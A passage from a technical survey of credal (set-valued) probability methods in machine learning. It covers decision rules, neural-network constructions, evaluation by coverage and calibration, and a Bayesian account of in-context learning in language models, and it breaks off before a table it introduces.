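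When a classifier has one distribution, the standard rule is to pick the most probable class. With a set of distributions, there are several possible rules. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares the main ones, three of which can return more than one option.

- Interval dominance drops an option if its highest expected utility is below another option's lowest.
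- Maximality, which comes from Walley, drops an option if some other option has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Corani and Zaffalon use this rule.
- E-admissibility, which comes from Levi, keeps an option only if at least one distribution in the set makes it the best.

Suppose a correct label is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. In the five-case example, all three rules return both classes, because the ranges for A and B overlap, neither class is more probable under every distribution, and each is the best choice under some distribution. With these payoffs and only two labels, the three rules always agree, ties aside.

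They differ when there are more options. Suppose the program can also refer the case to a specialist, which is worth 0.45 for certain, or order a pointless extra test and then choose label A, which is worth 0.1 less in every case than choosing label A without the test.

| Option | Range of expected utility | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| label A | 0.43 to 0.71 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
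| label B | 0.29 to 0.57 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| refer | 0.45 | keeps | keeps | drops |
| test, then label A | 0.33 to 0.61 | keeps | drops | drops |

Interval dominance keeps the pointless test because it compares only the ranges, which overlap. Maximality drops the test but keeps referral, because neither label is better than referral under every distribution. E-admissibility drops referral because, whatever the probability of A, one of the labels is worth at least 0.5. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) notes, every option that passes E-admissibility also passes maximality.

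Maxmin expected utility would choose referral, since its lowest value is 0.45, against 0.43 for label A and 0.29 for label B. This is a small version of Ellsberg's problem. No single probability for A could lead an expected-utility maximiser to refer the case when referral is worth 0.45, so a system that did so would be avoiding the option with unknown odds. Returning "A or B" does not imply a dislike of ambiguity. Corani and Zaffalon treat such classes as incomparable, as Levi does the bets on Ellsberg's urns.

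A simpler classifier could also return two labels whenever its top probability is below a threshold, such as 0.6. It would then return two labels for both records in the first table, although the longer one clearly favours A. To distinguish the two records, the program needs more than the averaged prediction, but not necessarily a set of priors. A Bayesian with one prior is also much more certain about the share of A after 100 cases than after five, and a designer could write a rule that uses this difference.

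### Building the set with neural networks

Neural networks don't count similar cases, so designers have to get the set of probabilities from somewhere else. One option is to use several Bayesian neural networks and skip the averaging, as in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023).

1. Choose K priors over the weights. One possible choice is Gaussians centred on positive, zero and negative values, with different widths.
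2. Choose S likelihoods, which in practice means S network designs.
3. Approximate the posterior for every combination of prior and likelihood with variational inference, which gives K × S trained networks.
4. For a new input, compute the predictive distribution of each network. The credal set contains these distributions and all their weighted averages.
5. Return the smallest group of classes that has a probability of at least, say, 0.9 under every distribution in the set.

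The paper illustrates the last step with three distributions over five classes. One distribution gives the top two classes a total of 0.95, but the others give them only 0.80. All three distributions reach 0.90 once the third class is included, so the method returns three classes.

The third step takes the most computation. Caprio and colleagues suggest using two to five priors and two to five likelihoods, which could mean training up to 25 Bayesian networks. Their image experiments used four networks of the same design, initialised with different random seeds, and treated these as four priors and one likelihood. The set in those experiments therefore came from random initialisation rather than considered opinions about the weights.

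The credal wrapper avoids extra training altogether. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, take an existing deep ensemble, or several samples from a Bayesian network, and record the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. The credal set contains every distribution that stays within these bounds. Since a program usually has to output one class, they then reduce the set to a single distribution, the intersection probability:

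p*(k) = lower(k) + α · (upper(k) − lower(k)),

where k is a class and α is the one number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The table works through their example of three weather predictors, for which α is 0.375.

| | Rainy | Sunny | Cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Member 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lower probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Upper probability | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
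| Ordinary average | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.367 |
| Intersection probability | 0.325 | 0.288 | 0.388 |

Both methods predict cloudy weather here, but their predictions can differ. If four members of an ensemble give class A a probability of 0.65 and the fifth gives it 0.05, the average is 0.53 and the prediction is A. The intersection probability of A is 0.35, so the prediction is B. The intersection probability depends only on the extremes, so one outlying member has as much influence as the other four together. Wang and colleagues consider this sensitivity useful, because averaging can produce a confident mistake when only a minority of members is right. However, it also means that one badly trained member can overturn a correct majority.

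The bounds also allow distributions that no mixture of the members could produce. In the weather example, 0.1 for rain, 0.6 for sun and 0.3 for cloud satisfies all the bounds. But only Member 2 gives rain a probability as low as 0.1, so a mixture with that probability would have to be Member 2 alone, which gives sun only 0.2. Apart from running the ensemble, the main computation is finding the highest and lowest entropy in the set, which becomes slow with 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues speed it up by keeping the most probable classes and merging the rest into one.

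Manchingal's thesis covers two designs in which a single network can output a range. In a credal-set interval neural network (CreINN), each weight has a lower and an upper value. If a weight lies between 1 and 2 and its input is 3, the product lies between 3 and 6. The network carries such ranges through every layer and ends with a lower and an upper probability for each class. It stores two values per weight, but only one network needs training. Credal deep ensembles (CreDE) keep ordinary weights and double the output layer, so that each member predicts both bounds for every class. The training loss gives extra weight to the hardest examples, to simulate future data that differ from the training data. The ensemble then averages its members' bounds. It needs about as much computation as an ordinary ensemble.

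Antonucci and Cattaneo (2011), in *Likelihood-Based Naive Credal Classifier*, consider every possible setting of a naive Bayes classifier and discard those whose relative likelihood falls below a cut-off. A setting's relative likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data divided by the probability that the best-fitting setting gives to them. In the five-case example, the best-fitting setting gives A a chance of 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, the remaining settings give A a chance between 0.34 and 0.82. A setting with even chances has a relative likelihood of 0.90, so the classifier returns both classes if the cut-off is below 0.90, and only A if it is higher.

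The same test can apply to neural networks, although nobody can list all the networks that pass it. A designer can train several networks to different degrees of fit and keep those above the cut-off. Decalibration takes less computation because it distorts the output of one trained network. It adds a constant to the network's score for one class on every training example, and increases the constant until the relative likelihood falls to the cut-off. The resulting probability for a new input is the upper bound for that class. Lowering the score in the same way gives the lower bound. In the five-case example, which has no features, this gives the same range of 0.34 to 0.82.

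Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, use an evidential network, which converts an input into a virtual count for each class. The virtual count is the number of training examples in the class multiplied by a measure of how typical the input is of that class. To get the prediction, the network adds 1 to each count and divides by the new total, which is the Dirichlet formula with one imaginary case per class. They train several such networks from different seeds and take all weighted averages of their predictions as the credal set. If the total uncertainty is too high, the system abstains and reports whether the aleatoric or the epistemic part is excessive. A second version uses an interval of distributions and needs only one trained model.

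Under this formula, if all the networks give an unfamiliar input virtual counts near zero, they all predict a nearly even split between the classes. The set then shrinks to almost a single point, and the system treats its uncertainty as chance rather than lack of knowledge. The imprecise Dirichlet model would produce a wide set from the same counts. With two classes and no cases, it gives each class a range from 0 to 1. The evidential method therefore depends on its networks disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs, as an ordinary ensemble does.

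### Learning from annotators who disagree

The methods described so far train on one label per example and get the set of probabilities from priors, seeds or model fit. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, point out that people who label data often disagree, and that the usual training methods discard this disagreement before training begins. Retraining a network from new seeds can't recover it. Wang and Chau's method, the pessimistic-optimistic credal classifier, uses credal sets as training labels.

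Suppose ten people label a photograph, and seven choose "cat", two choose "dog" and one chooses "fox". An ordinary soft label would give these classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Wang and Chau keep only the share of the most popular class and treat it as a minimum, so their credal label contains every distribution that gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.7.

The network has one shared body and two output layers, called heads. In each training step, both heads receive the least or most favourable target in the credal label.

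1. The pessimistic head's target puts 0.7 on "cat" and the remaining 0.3 on the class to which the head currently gives the lowest probability. This is the distribution that makes the head's loss as large as possible.
2. The optimistic head's target puts 0.7 on "cat" and the remaining 0.3 on the class to which the head currently gives the highest probability. If that class is "cat", the target is 100% "cat".
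3. The program adjusts the network to reduce both losses.

For a new image, the credal set is the straight line between the two heads' predictions. The midpoint determines the predicted label, and the distance between the ends measures epistemic uncertainty. The method needs little more computation than an ordinary network, because it mainly adds a second head, and finding the two targets takes only a scan through the classes.

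If the network fitted this photograph perfectly, the pessimistic head would settle at 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and the optimistic head would normally settle at 1, 0 and 0. Every distribution on the line between them gives "dog" and "fox" equal probabilities, so the output set would leave out the annotators' distribution of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The width would be 0.3, the share of annotators who did not choose "cat".

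That width does not depend on the number of annotators. Seven out of ten and 7,000 out of 10,000 give the same credal label, although the larger group establishes the share of "cat" labels almost exactly. By contrast, the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives "cat" a range of 0.58 to 0.75 for ten people and a range narrower than 0.001 for 10,000. If the photograph is blurred and people will always split 70–30 over it, the uncertainty is aleatoric, but the output would still be a wide set. Wang and Chau define their epistemic uncertainty as ambiguity about which label distribution the annotations support, and the construction fits that definition best when there are few annotators.

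### Credal output in transformers and language models

The credal wrapper uses only a network's final probabilities, so it works with an unmodified transformer, the network design behind current language models. Wang and colleagues included an image transformer in their tests.

Changing the output layer itself is harder. In 2022, Manchingal proposed a network that scores sets of classes as well as single classes. Suppose it assigns a mass of 0.5 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.3 to the set "A or B". The 0.3 is support that the evidence does not divide between A and B. The lower probability of A is then 0.5 and the upper probability is 0.8. Such masses define a belief function. The method is difficult to scale because ten classes have 1,013 subsets with at least two members, and the number roughly doubles with every added class. Manchingal's later work therefore selects a limited number of sets before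 training, 20 in one series of tests.

Manchingal's thesis applies this approach to Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The modified model predicts a belief function over possible next tokens. A program converts the belief function into masses, converts the masses into one probability distribution, and samples the next token from it. The set of probabilities is available at each step as a measure of uncertainty, but the text comes from a single distribution, as in an ordinary language model.

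A credal output layer gives a language model a set of probability distributions over the next token. The set may be wide because "sofa" and "couch" would both fit the sentence, even if the training data leave no doubt about what the piece of furniture is. The layer therefore doesn't by itself give the model a set of probabilities for events in the world.

### Who decides how wide the set is

An obvious objection to all of these methods is that the width of the probability ranges depends on the designer's choices. In the five-case example, the classifier returns both classes when s = 2. With s = 1, A's range is 0.50 to 0.67 and B's is 0.33 to 0.50. A is more probable for every t above 0, and since Corani and Zaffalon exclude the prior with t = 0, the classifier returns A alone. Walley argued for values of s between 1 and 2, so both results come from recommended settings. Adding members to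 an ensemble can widen the wrapper's bounds but never narrow them. In the five-case example, moving the likelihood cut-off past 0.90 also changes the answer.

Corani and Zaffalon accept that choosing s sets the strength of the prior ignorance, but reply that complete ignorance is incompatible with learning, so some limit is necessary. The choice of s also matters less as data accumulate. With 57 cases against 43, the classifier returns A for any s up to 14. This reply works well for counts, because s can affect only close decisions.

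However, the answer depends on accurate records. If each recorded class has even a small chance of being wrong, the imprecise Dirichlet model's probability range for the next true class stays at 0 to 1 no matter how many cases there are. This is because the set includes priors that give a probability of almost 1 to class A never occurring. One case of A rules out these priors if records are always correct, but if records can be wrong, every recorded case of A can be attributed to error under such a prior. Learning then requires a narrower set of priors, which the designer again has to choose.

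Caprio and colleagues respond that Bayesian methods with a single prior also depend on the designer's choices, and that a credal set at least makes those choices explicit. They add that the set can "self-regulate", meaning that if the priors conflict with the data, the posteriors spread out and the measured epistemic uncertainty rises. They also prove that the credal set is never further from the true distribution than any one of its members. This holds for any set because the distance is measured to the nearest member, and enlarging the set can never increase that distance. The result does not tell the user which member is nearest. Self-regulation can also fail because, as Caprio and colleagues acknowledge, variational inference could in theory map several different posteriors to the same approximation, leaving no spread. They propose choosing another approximation if this happens.

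More training data settles s but not the width of an ensemble's set, which still depends on the number of members and how differently they were trained. Wang and colleagues argue that a few sampled distributions are limited evidence about the exact one, and that bounds express this better than an average does. But the true probability may lie outside the range of five predictions, and five networks with the same design and data can make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues' case for the wrapper therefore rests mainly on its experimental results. Wang and Chau prove a bound on the error of their averaged predictor, but they assume that almost every credal label contains the true label distribution. In the cat example, that assumption fails if the next thousand annotators choose "cat" only 60% of the time.

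## How set-valued predictions are measured and tested

An ordinary classifier makes a mistake when it picks the wrong class, but it is harder to say when a set of probabilities is wrong. Suppose a credal classifier gives "cat" a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the picture shows a dog. The set may still be right, because an event with probability 0.7 fails to happen three times in ten. Researchers call a credal set valid if it contains the true class distribution for the input, meaning the share of each label the input would receive if it could be labeled many times. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that assuming a valid set is weaker than assuming access to the true distribution. But nobody observes that distribution, and most datasets have only one label per item.

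### Datasets with many labels per item

In a few datasets, many people labelled the same items. CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels for each test image in CIFAR-10. ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each pair of sentences, recording whether people think that one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, treated the annotators' shares as the true distribution and scored credal classifiers on two measures:

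coverage = share of test items whose true distribution lies in the predicted set

efficiency = 1 − average of (upper probability − lower probability) over items and classes

A set that contains every possible distribution has a coverage of 1 and an efficiency of 0. A single distribution has an efficiency of 1, but it covers the truth only if it matches the annotators' shares exactly. Löhr and colleagues therefore call one classifier better than another only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. This rule can't rank a credal classifier against an averaged ensemble, because the average always has higher efficiency and almost always has lower coverage.

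Ten tosses of a fair coin that give six heads illustrate the trade-off between including the true probability and keeping the set small. The best-fitting chance of heads is 0.6, and the true chance of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82. A set that keeps only chances with a relative likelihood of at least 0.9 misses the true chance. Lowering the cut-off to 0.8 includes it but also widens the set. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) shows that for networks too, each higher cut-off gives a smaller set nested inside the previous one.

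Löhr and colleagues' method builds its set with a likelihood cut-off and starts each network with a strong bias towards a particular class to keep the networks diverse. It could reach high coverage on ChaosNLI, while weighted averages of an ordinary ensemble's members reached only low coverage. The credal wrapper, also applied to an ordinary ensemble, did about as well as their method at one level of coverage. Credal deep ensembles had poor coverage because their training loss pushes the lower and upper probabilities together, which leaves almost a single distribution.

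The annotators' shares are uncertain. If 90% of all people would call a picture a cat, the share among 50 annotators will typically fall between 0.86 and 0.94. A narrow set around 0.9 would be valid but would often fail the test. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) acknowledges a similar limit. Its method guarantees a chosen rate of coverage, but with annotator data the guarantee holds for the noisy shares and not directly for the true ones. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) argues that a guarantee relative to pooled expert opinion is the best possible, since nobody sees labels from the true distribution.

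Coverage can also rise without better evidence, because adding members to an ensemble never narrows its set and so never lowers coverage. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls it a paradox that gathering another source of information increases the measured lack of knowledge.

### Testing a set with one label per item

With one label per item, researchers can test a weaker property, calibration. A classifier is calibrated in distribution if, among all inputs that receive the same predicted distribution, the classes occur in the predicted proportions. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, call a credal classifier calibrated if some mixture of its members, with weights that may vary by input, is calibrated in this sense.

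A valid set always meets this requirement, so failing the test is evidence that a set is invalid. But an invalid set can also pass. Suppose half of a hospital's scans have a 0.9 chance of showing a tumour and half have a 0.1 chance. A classifier that returns the range 0.4 to 0.6 for every scan is wrong about all of them. It still passes because its range includes 0.5, and a constant prediction of 0.5 is calibrated when half of the scans show a tumour.

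The test has three steps.

1. Train a small network on separate data to choose the weights for each input. Its loss combines predictive accuracy with a measure of calibration error.
2. Compute the calibration error of the resulting mixture on the test data.
3. Draw artificial labels from the mixture's own predictions many times and compute the calibration error each time. If the real error is larger than, say, 95% of the artificial ones, reject the claim that the set contains a calibrated mixture.

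An earlier test, in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022), looked for one fixed mixture that worked for every input. In simulations where the truth was known, Jürgens and colleagues found that this test was usually too cautious and that their own test's false alarm rate was closer to the chosen level. Their test can still raise too many false alarms if the small network fails to find the best mixture.

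They then applied the test to deep ensembles of ten networks and to dropout networks run ten times. It rejected calibration more often on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, and the dropout networks were less well calibrated than the ensembles. The results depended heavily on which of four calibration errors they used. The one based on Kullback–Leibler divergence led to the fewest rejections, possibly because it resembles the loss used in training.

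### Measuring how much uncertainty a set expresses

Whether a set is valid and how much uncertainty it expresses are separate questions. For the second, most credal methods use the range of entropies in the set C:

epistemic = max over p in C of H(p) − min over p in C of H(p).

The maximum, called the upper entropy, represents total uncertainty. The minimum, called the lower entropy, represents aleatoric uncertainty. The table gives the values for three ranges of the probability of one of two classes.

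| Range | Width | Upper entropy | Lower entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 bit | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |

The wide range scores far higher than the range from 0.4 to 0.6, as it should. But the range from 0 to 0.2 scores highest, although it is only a quarter as wide as the first. Entropy changes quickly near certainty and barely changes near an even chance, so the score depends on a set's position as well as its size.

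The credal score also differs from the score for averaged predictions. If the members of an ensemble assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to a tumour, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.35 bits under the averaging formula and 0.53 bits under the credal one. The middle member lowers the averaged score but doesn't affect the credal score, which depends only on the highest and lowest probabilities.

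Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure*, argue that volume works as a measure of a set's size for two classes but not for more. With two classes, the volume is the length of an interval. It grows when the set grows, falls to zero when the bounds meet, and does not depend on where the interval lies.

With three classes, the possible distributions form a triangle, and the volume of a credal set is its area. The set for Ellsberg's three-colour urn is a line segment, because the probability of red is fixed at 1/3. Its area is zero, which would normally indicate no epistemic uncertainty, even though the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The entropy difference for this set, however, is 0.67 bits.

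Sale and colleagues show that measuring flat sets by their length instead creates new problems. A triangle with a base of 1 and a height of 0.1 has an area of 0.05, while its base alone has a length of 1, so the smaller set would get the higher score. As the triangle's height shrank towards zero, its score would also approach zero, then jump to 1 when only the base was left.

Volume also becomes unstable as the number of classes grows, because most of a high-dimensional shape's volume lies close to its boundary. Shrinking a set by 5% in every direction removes 5% of its volume with two classes, 37% with ten, and nearly all of it with 1,000. Sale and colleagues consider this a serious problem because the boundaries of a credal set are often arbitrary. Volumes also can't be compared between problems with different numbers of classes. The set of all distributions over ten classes, which represents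 total ignorance, has a volume of about 0.000009, while a set that gives one of two classes a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 has a volume of 0.28.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Most comparisons between credal and ordinary methods use out-of-distribution detection, which means spotting images from a different dataset. Izmailov and colleagues also tested their reference on this task. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) explains that researchers use the task because epistemic uncertainty has no true value to compare with. Papers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

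Wang and colleagues' tests of the credal wrapper give the most informative comparison, because the credal and ordinary scores come from the same ensembles of five ResNet-50 networks. The table gives the average AUROC over 15 runs, in percent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Tiny-ImageNet contains smaller versions of ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-O contains unfamiliar images for testing ImageNet classifiers.

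| Training data and unfamiliar data | Entropy of the average | Upper entropy of the set | Epistemic score from averaging | Upper minus lower entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 94.80 | 95.44 | 89.58 | 93.77 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 88.80 | 89.30 | 86.87 | 88.78 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 78.53 | 80.71 | 73.83 | 80.22 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 80.75 | 81.46 | 78.80 | 81.00 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 50.20 | 54.87 | 65.70 | 66.20 |

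Of the two epistemic scores, the credal one does better on every pair, by up to 6.4 points. But the entropy of the averaged prediction, which doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, does better than the credal epistemic score for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and nearly matches it for Tiny-ImageNet. If each side uses its better score on each pair, the credal advantage falls to 2.2 points for CIFAR-100 against SVHN and to between 0.5 and 0.7 points elsewhere. The 2.2-point gain is about as large as the variation between runs.

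Wang and colleagues also report consistent improvements for variational Bayesian networks, using five samples from each. Caprio and colleagues report that credal Bayesian networks outperform ensembles of Bayesian networks, including on motion prediction for self-driving cars and on blood glucose control. They compared their method only with other Bayesian ones, arguing that non-Bayesian methods have no counterpart to a prior over weights. Löhr and colleagues compared it with other credal classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, credal Bayesian networks scored 90.7%, compared with 95.7% for the credal wrapper and 94.3% for credal deep ensembles.

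Those tests did not include an ordinary averaged ensemble, but they showed how the width of the set affects detection. The table gives the AUROC of Löhr and colleagues' method at different likelihood cut-offs.

| Cut-off | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.8 | 91.6 |
| 0.8 | 90.6 | 88.4 |
| 0.6 | 86.2 | 85.2 |
| 0.4 | 73.9 | 79.6 |
| 0.2 | 58.2 | 70.0 |

Lower cut-offs give wider sets, which tend to cover the true distribution more often but are worse for detecting unfamiliar images. Detection gets worse because a low cut-off admits networks that fit the training data badly, and these disagree about familiar images as well as unfamiliar ones. A good detection score is therefore poor evidence that a set is valid.

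Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, compress an ensemble into one network that outputs probability intervals. They report uncertainty estimates "superior or comparable" to those of several existing methods, but the main benefit they claim is that the network needs much less computation than an ensemble. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that credal deep ensembles detect unfamiliar data better than standard ensembles and perform comparably on familiar data.

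### Rejecting uncertain cases

Wang and Chau use selective classification rather than out-of-distribution detection because their classifier represents ambiguity in the labels, not how unusual the images are. Selective classification rejects the predictions with the highest uncertainty and measures accuracy on the rest. The rejection score in the table below is this accuracy averaged over all rejection rates. The table compares their credal classifier with an ensemble of five networks and with Monte Carlo dropout. Its figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

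| Training labels | Measure | Credal classifier | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, CIFAR-10H | accuracy | 87.0 | 87.0 | 85.6 |
| | rejection score | 97.1 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| Another network's softened predictions, CIFAR-100 | accuracy | 77.2 | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| | rejection score | 90.6 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| Labels smoothed by 5%, CIFAR-100 | accuracy | 79.3 | 80.3 | 76.1 |
| | rejection score | 93.4 | 93.8 | 91.8 |

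With human annotators, the credal classifier's lead over the ensemble is no larger than the variation between runs. With smoothed labels, the ensemble is ahead. The credal classifier leads by a wide margin only when it learns from softened predictions, but there it is also 4.5 points more accurate before rejecting anything. The rejection score rises with accuracy even if the uncertainty scores are no better, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from better uncertainty scores.

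Wang and Chau also combine accuracy, calibration and the rejection score into one balanced score, and their classifier scores higher than the ensemble in almost every setting. The formula rescales each measure so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which magnifies small differences. On CIFAR-10H, the credal classifier scores 86.0 and the ensemble 77.6, mainly because the classifier's calibration error was 2.9% and the ensemble's was 4.3%. The credal classifier does need far less computation than the ensemble's five networks.

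Active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people should label next, would be a natural further test. Wang and colleagues point out that the program should avoid inputs whose uncertainty comes mostly from chance, because it learns little from their labels. Jürgens and colleagues list active learning among the usual indirect tests of epistemic uncertainty, but note that recent studies question how informative such tests are. The comparisons above used other tasks, so they do not show whether choosing examples by credal scores works better than choosing them by an ensemble's disagreement.

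### The set or the score

The wrapper's gains come from the formula for the uncertainty score. All four scores in Wang and colleagues' comparison use the same five predictions, which an ordinary ensemble also produces before averaging them. A Bayesian who gives each network a weight of 1/5 could calculate the same upper and lower entropies without giving up her single prior. The shape of the set matters little for detection. In Löhr and colleagues' tests on SVHN, the wrapper's set scored 95.7% and the smaller set of weighted averages of an ensemble's members scored 95.5%.

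Wang and Chau measured their classifier's accuracy and calibration on the midpoint between its two heads, which is a single distribution. Training with credal labels improved that distribution in some settings, but a classifier that output only the midpoint would have the same accuracy and calibration.

Coverage is the measure that could show an advantage specific to sets. Löhr and colleagues left ordinary Bayesian methods out of the coverage comparison because coverage isn't well defined for a weighting over distributions. But a Bayesian could report the range for each class's probability that holds 95% of her posterior weight, and researchers could score these ranges for coverage and width alongside credal sets. Even that comparison would not test decisions, because, as *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes, coverage and efficiency are properties of the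 set and involve no decision rule or loss.

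## In-context learning as prediction from a single implicit prior

An ordinary language model has no built-in credal set, but it often has to predict from a few examples. For example, a user can list twenty patients with their symptoms and diagnoses, add a new patient with only the symptom, and see the probability that the model gives to each diagnosis. In-context learning is this kind of prediction from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights.

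One explanation of in-context learning is that the model predicts as a Bayesian would, starting from a prior over the tasks the examples could come from. Researchers call this prior implicit because the model never outputs it. If this explanation is right, a single prior accounts for the model's predictions under uncertainty, so those predictions are no reason to attribute a set of priors to the model.

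### Why training favours a posterior predictive

A language model is trained on text to minimise log loss, which for each token is −log of the probability the model assigned to that token given the preceding ones. Suppose the training sequences come from many tasks, and let π(θ) be the share that comes from task θ. Let c be the part of a sequence so far, and q(y | c) the model's probability that y comes next.

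1. Among training sequences that begin with c, the next item is y with probability p(y | c) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | c) dθ. Here p(θ | c) is the probability that Bayes' rule gives to task θ after c, with π as the prior. So p(y | c) is the posterior predictive.
2. The model's average loss after c is −Σ p(y | c) log q(y | c).
3. This sum equals the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p.
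4. The model can't change the entropy of p. The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the predictor with the lowest average loss outputs the posterior predictive.

Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time. After a single head, the probability that the coin is the heads-biased one is 0.9, so the next toss is heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model can learn to predict 0.82 without being told that there are two coins, because that prediction has an average log loss of 0.68 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for a prediction of 0.9.

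Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) state this result as a theorem in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. They add that it describes the best predictor but doesn't show that any particular network can learn it. The argument also constrains predictions only for contexts that occur in training, and it doesn't cover post-training on rewards, which optimises something other than log loss on the original text.

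### A coin with a uniform prior

A uniform prior treats every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the posterior predictive probability of heads is

(h + 1) / (n + 2),

which is the formula for class counts with one imaginary case in each class. Three heads in four tosses give 4/6, or 2/3.

Now suppose the Bayesian imagines the next toss before it happens. If it lands heads, she will have seen four heads in five tosses and her probability will be 5/7. If it lands tails, it will be 4/7. She expects heads with probability 2/3, so her expected next prediction is

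2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 10/21 + 4/21 = 2/3,

which is her current prediction. This is the martingale property, named after the term for a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. It follows that she gives every future toss the same probability, however far ahead:

p(toss n+1 is heads | first n tosses) = p(toss n+k is heads | first n tosses), for every k.

Imagined data can't teach her anything on average.

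Her predictions are also exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on its order. Three heads followed by a tail has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. A tail followed by three heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. De Finetti's theorem gives the converse, that anyone whose predictions for an endless series of tosses are exchangeable predicts exactly as if she had one prior over the coin's chance of heads. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) points out that the theorem applies to a transformer only if its own distribution over sequences is exchangeable.

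Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, but some predictors that have it still depend on the order of the observations. A violation therefore rules out a single prior over fixed coins, while satisfying the property does not quite establish one.

### Transformers trained on known priors

Xie and colleagues gave an early theoretical version of the Bayesian explanation in 2021. They studied an idealised language model that had perfectly learned text generated by hidden Markov models, in which each word depends on an unobserved state that changes from step to step. They proved that, under further assumptions, such a model implicitly infers the concept behind a prompt. In the same year, Müller and colleagues introduced prior-data fitted networks, transformers trained on artificial datasets drawn from a prior that the designer chooses.

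Agarwal and colleagues used the same approach to check transformers against exact answers. In one task, each sequence uses a new secret code that assigns each number from 1 to 20 a partner from the same range, with no partner used twice. The sequence reveals the pairs one at a time, and the network must predict the partner of a number it has not yet seen. After 12 pairs, 8 partners remain, each with a probability of 1/8, so the correct entropy is 3 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, too many to memorise. A transformer with 2.67 million weights matched the correct entropy to within 0.003 bits on average over 2,000 new codes. A network of similar size without attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens, was wrong by 1.85 bits.

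Agarwal and colleagues also trained a transformer on hidden Markov models with five states. Its average error was below 0.0001 bits for sequences of the training length, 20 steps, and rose to 0.029 bits at 50 steps. A transformer in a separate comparison of network designs had an error of 0.049 bits on this task, so how close a network gets depends on its training. Different distributions can have the same entropy, so they also compared the full distributions. The average total variation distance was 0.027 for the codes and 0.018 for the hidden Markov models.

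These experiments show that transformers can learn to predict from a single prior when the designer trains and tests them on data from that prior. A language model trains on internet text, where nobody knows the mix of tasks, so researchers have to infer its prior from its behaviour.

### Language models given coin flips

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the probabilities that open models gave to "heads" and "tails" when asked about a coin. Across 50 wordings of the question, with no previous flips, every model favoured heads. When the prompt included a sentence such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time", models without post-training mostly still gave heads 60% to 80%, whatever X was. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better. This matters for urn experiments because a model that ignores the stated odds is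 not treating them as known.

Example flips in the prompt improved the predictions more than statements did. As few as three flips helped noticeably, although 100 did not remove all the error. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models update roughly as Bayesians do and that most of the error comes from poor priors.

Their fit complicates this conclusion. They gave each model 100 flips, 50 from a coin with a 75% chance of heads and then 50 from one with a 25% chance, and fit its predictions with a counting rule that discounts old flips. The rule keeps one weight for heads and one for tails. After each flip, it multiplies both weights by a factor γ and adds 1 to the side that came up. With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian counting. The total weight of the evidence cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which the table gives in brackets as a number of flips.

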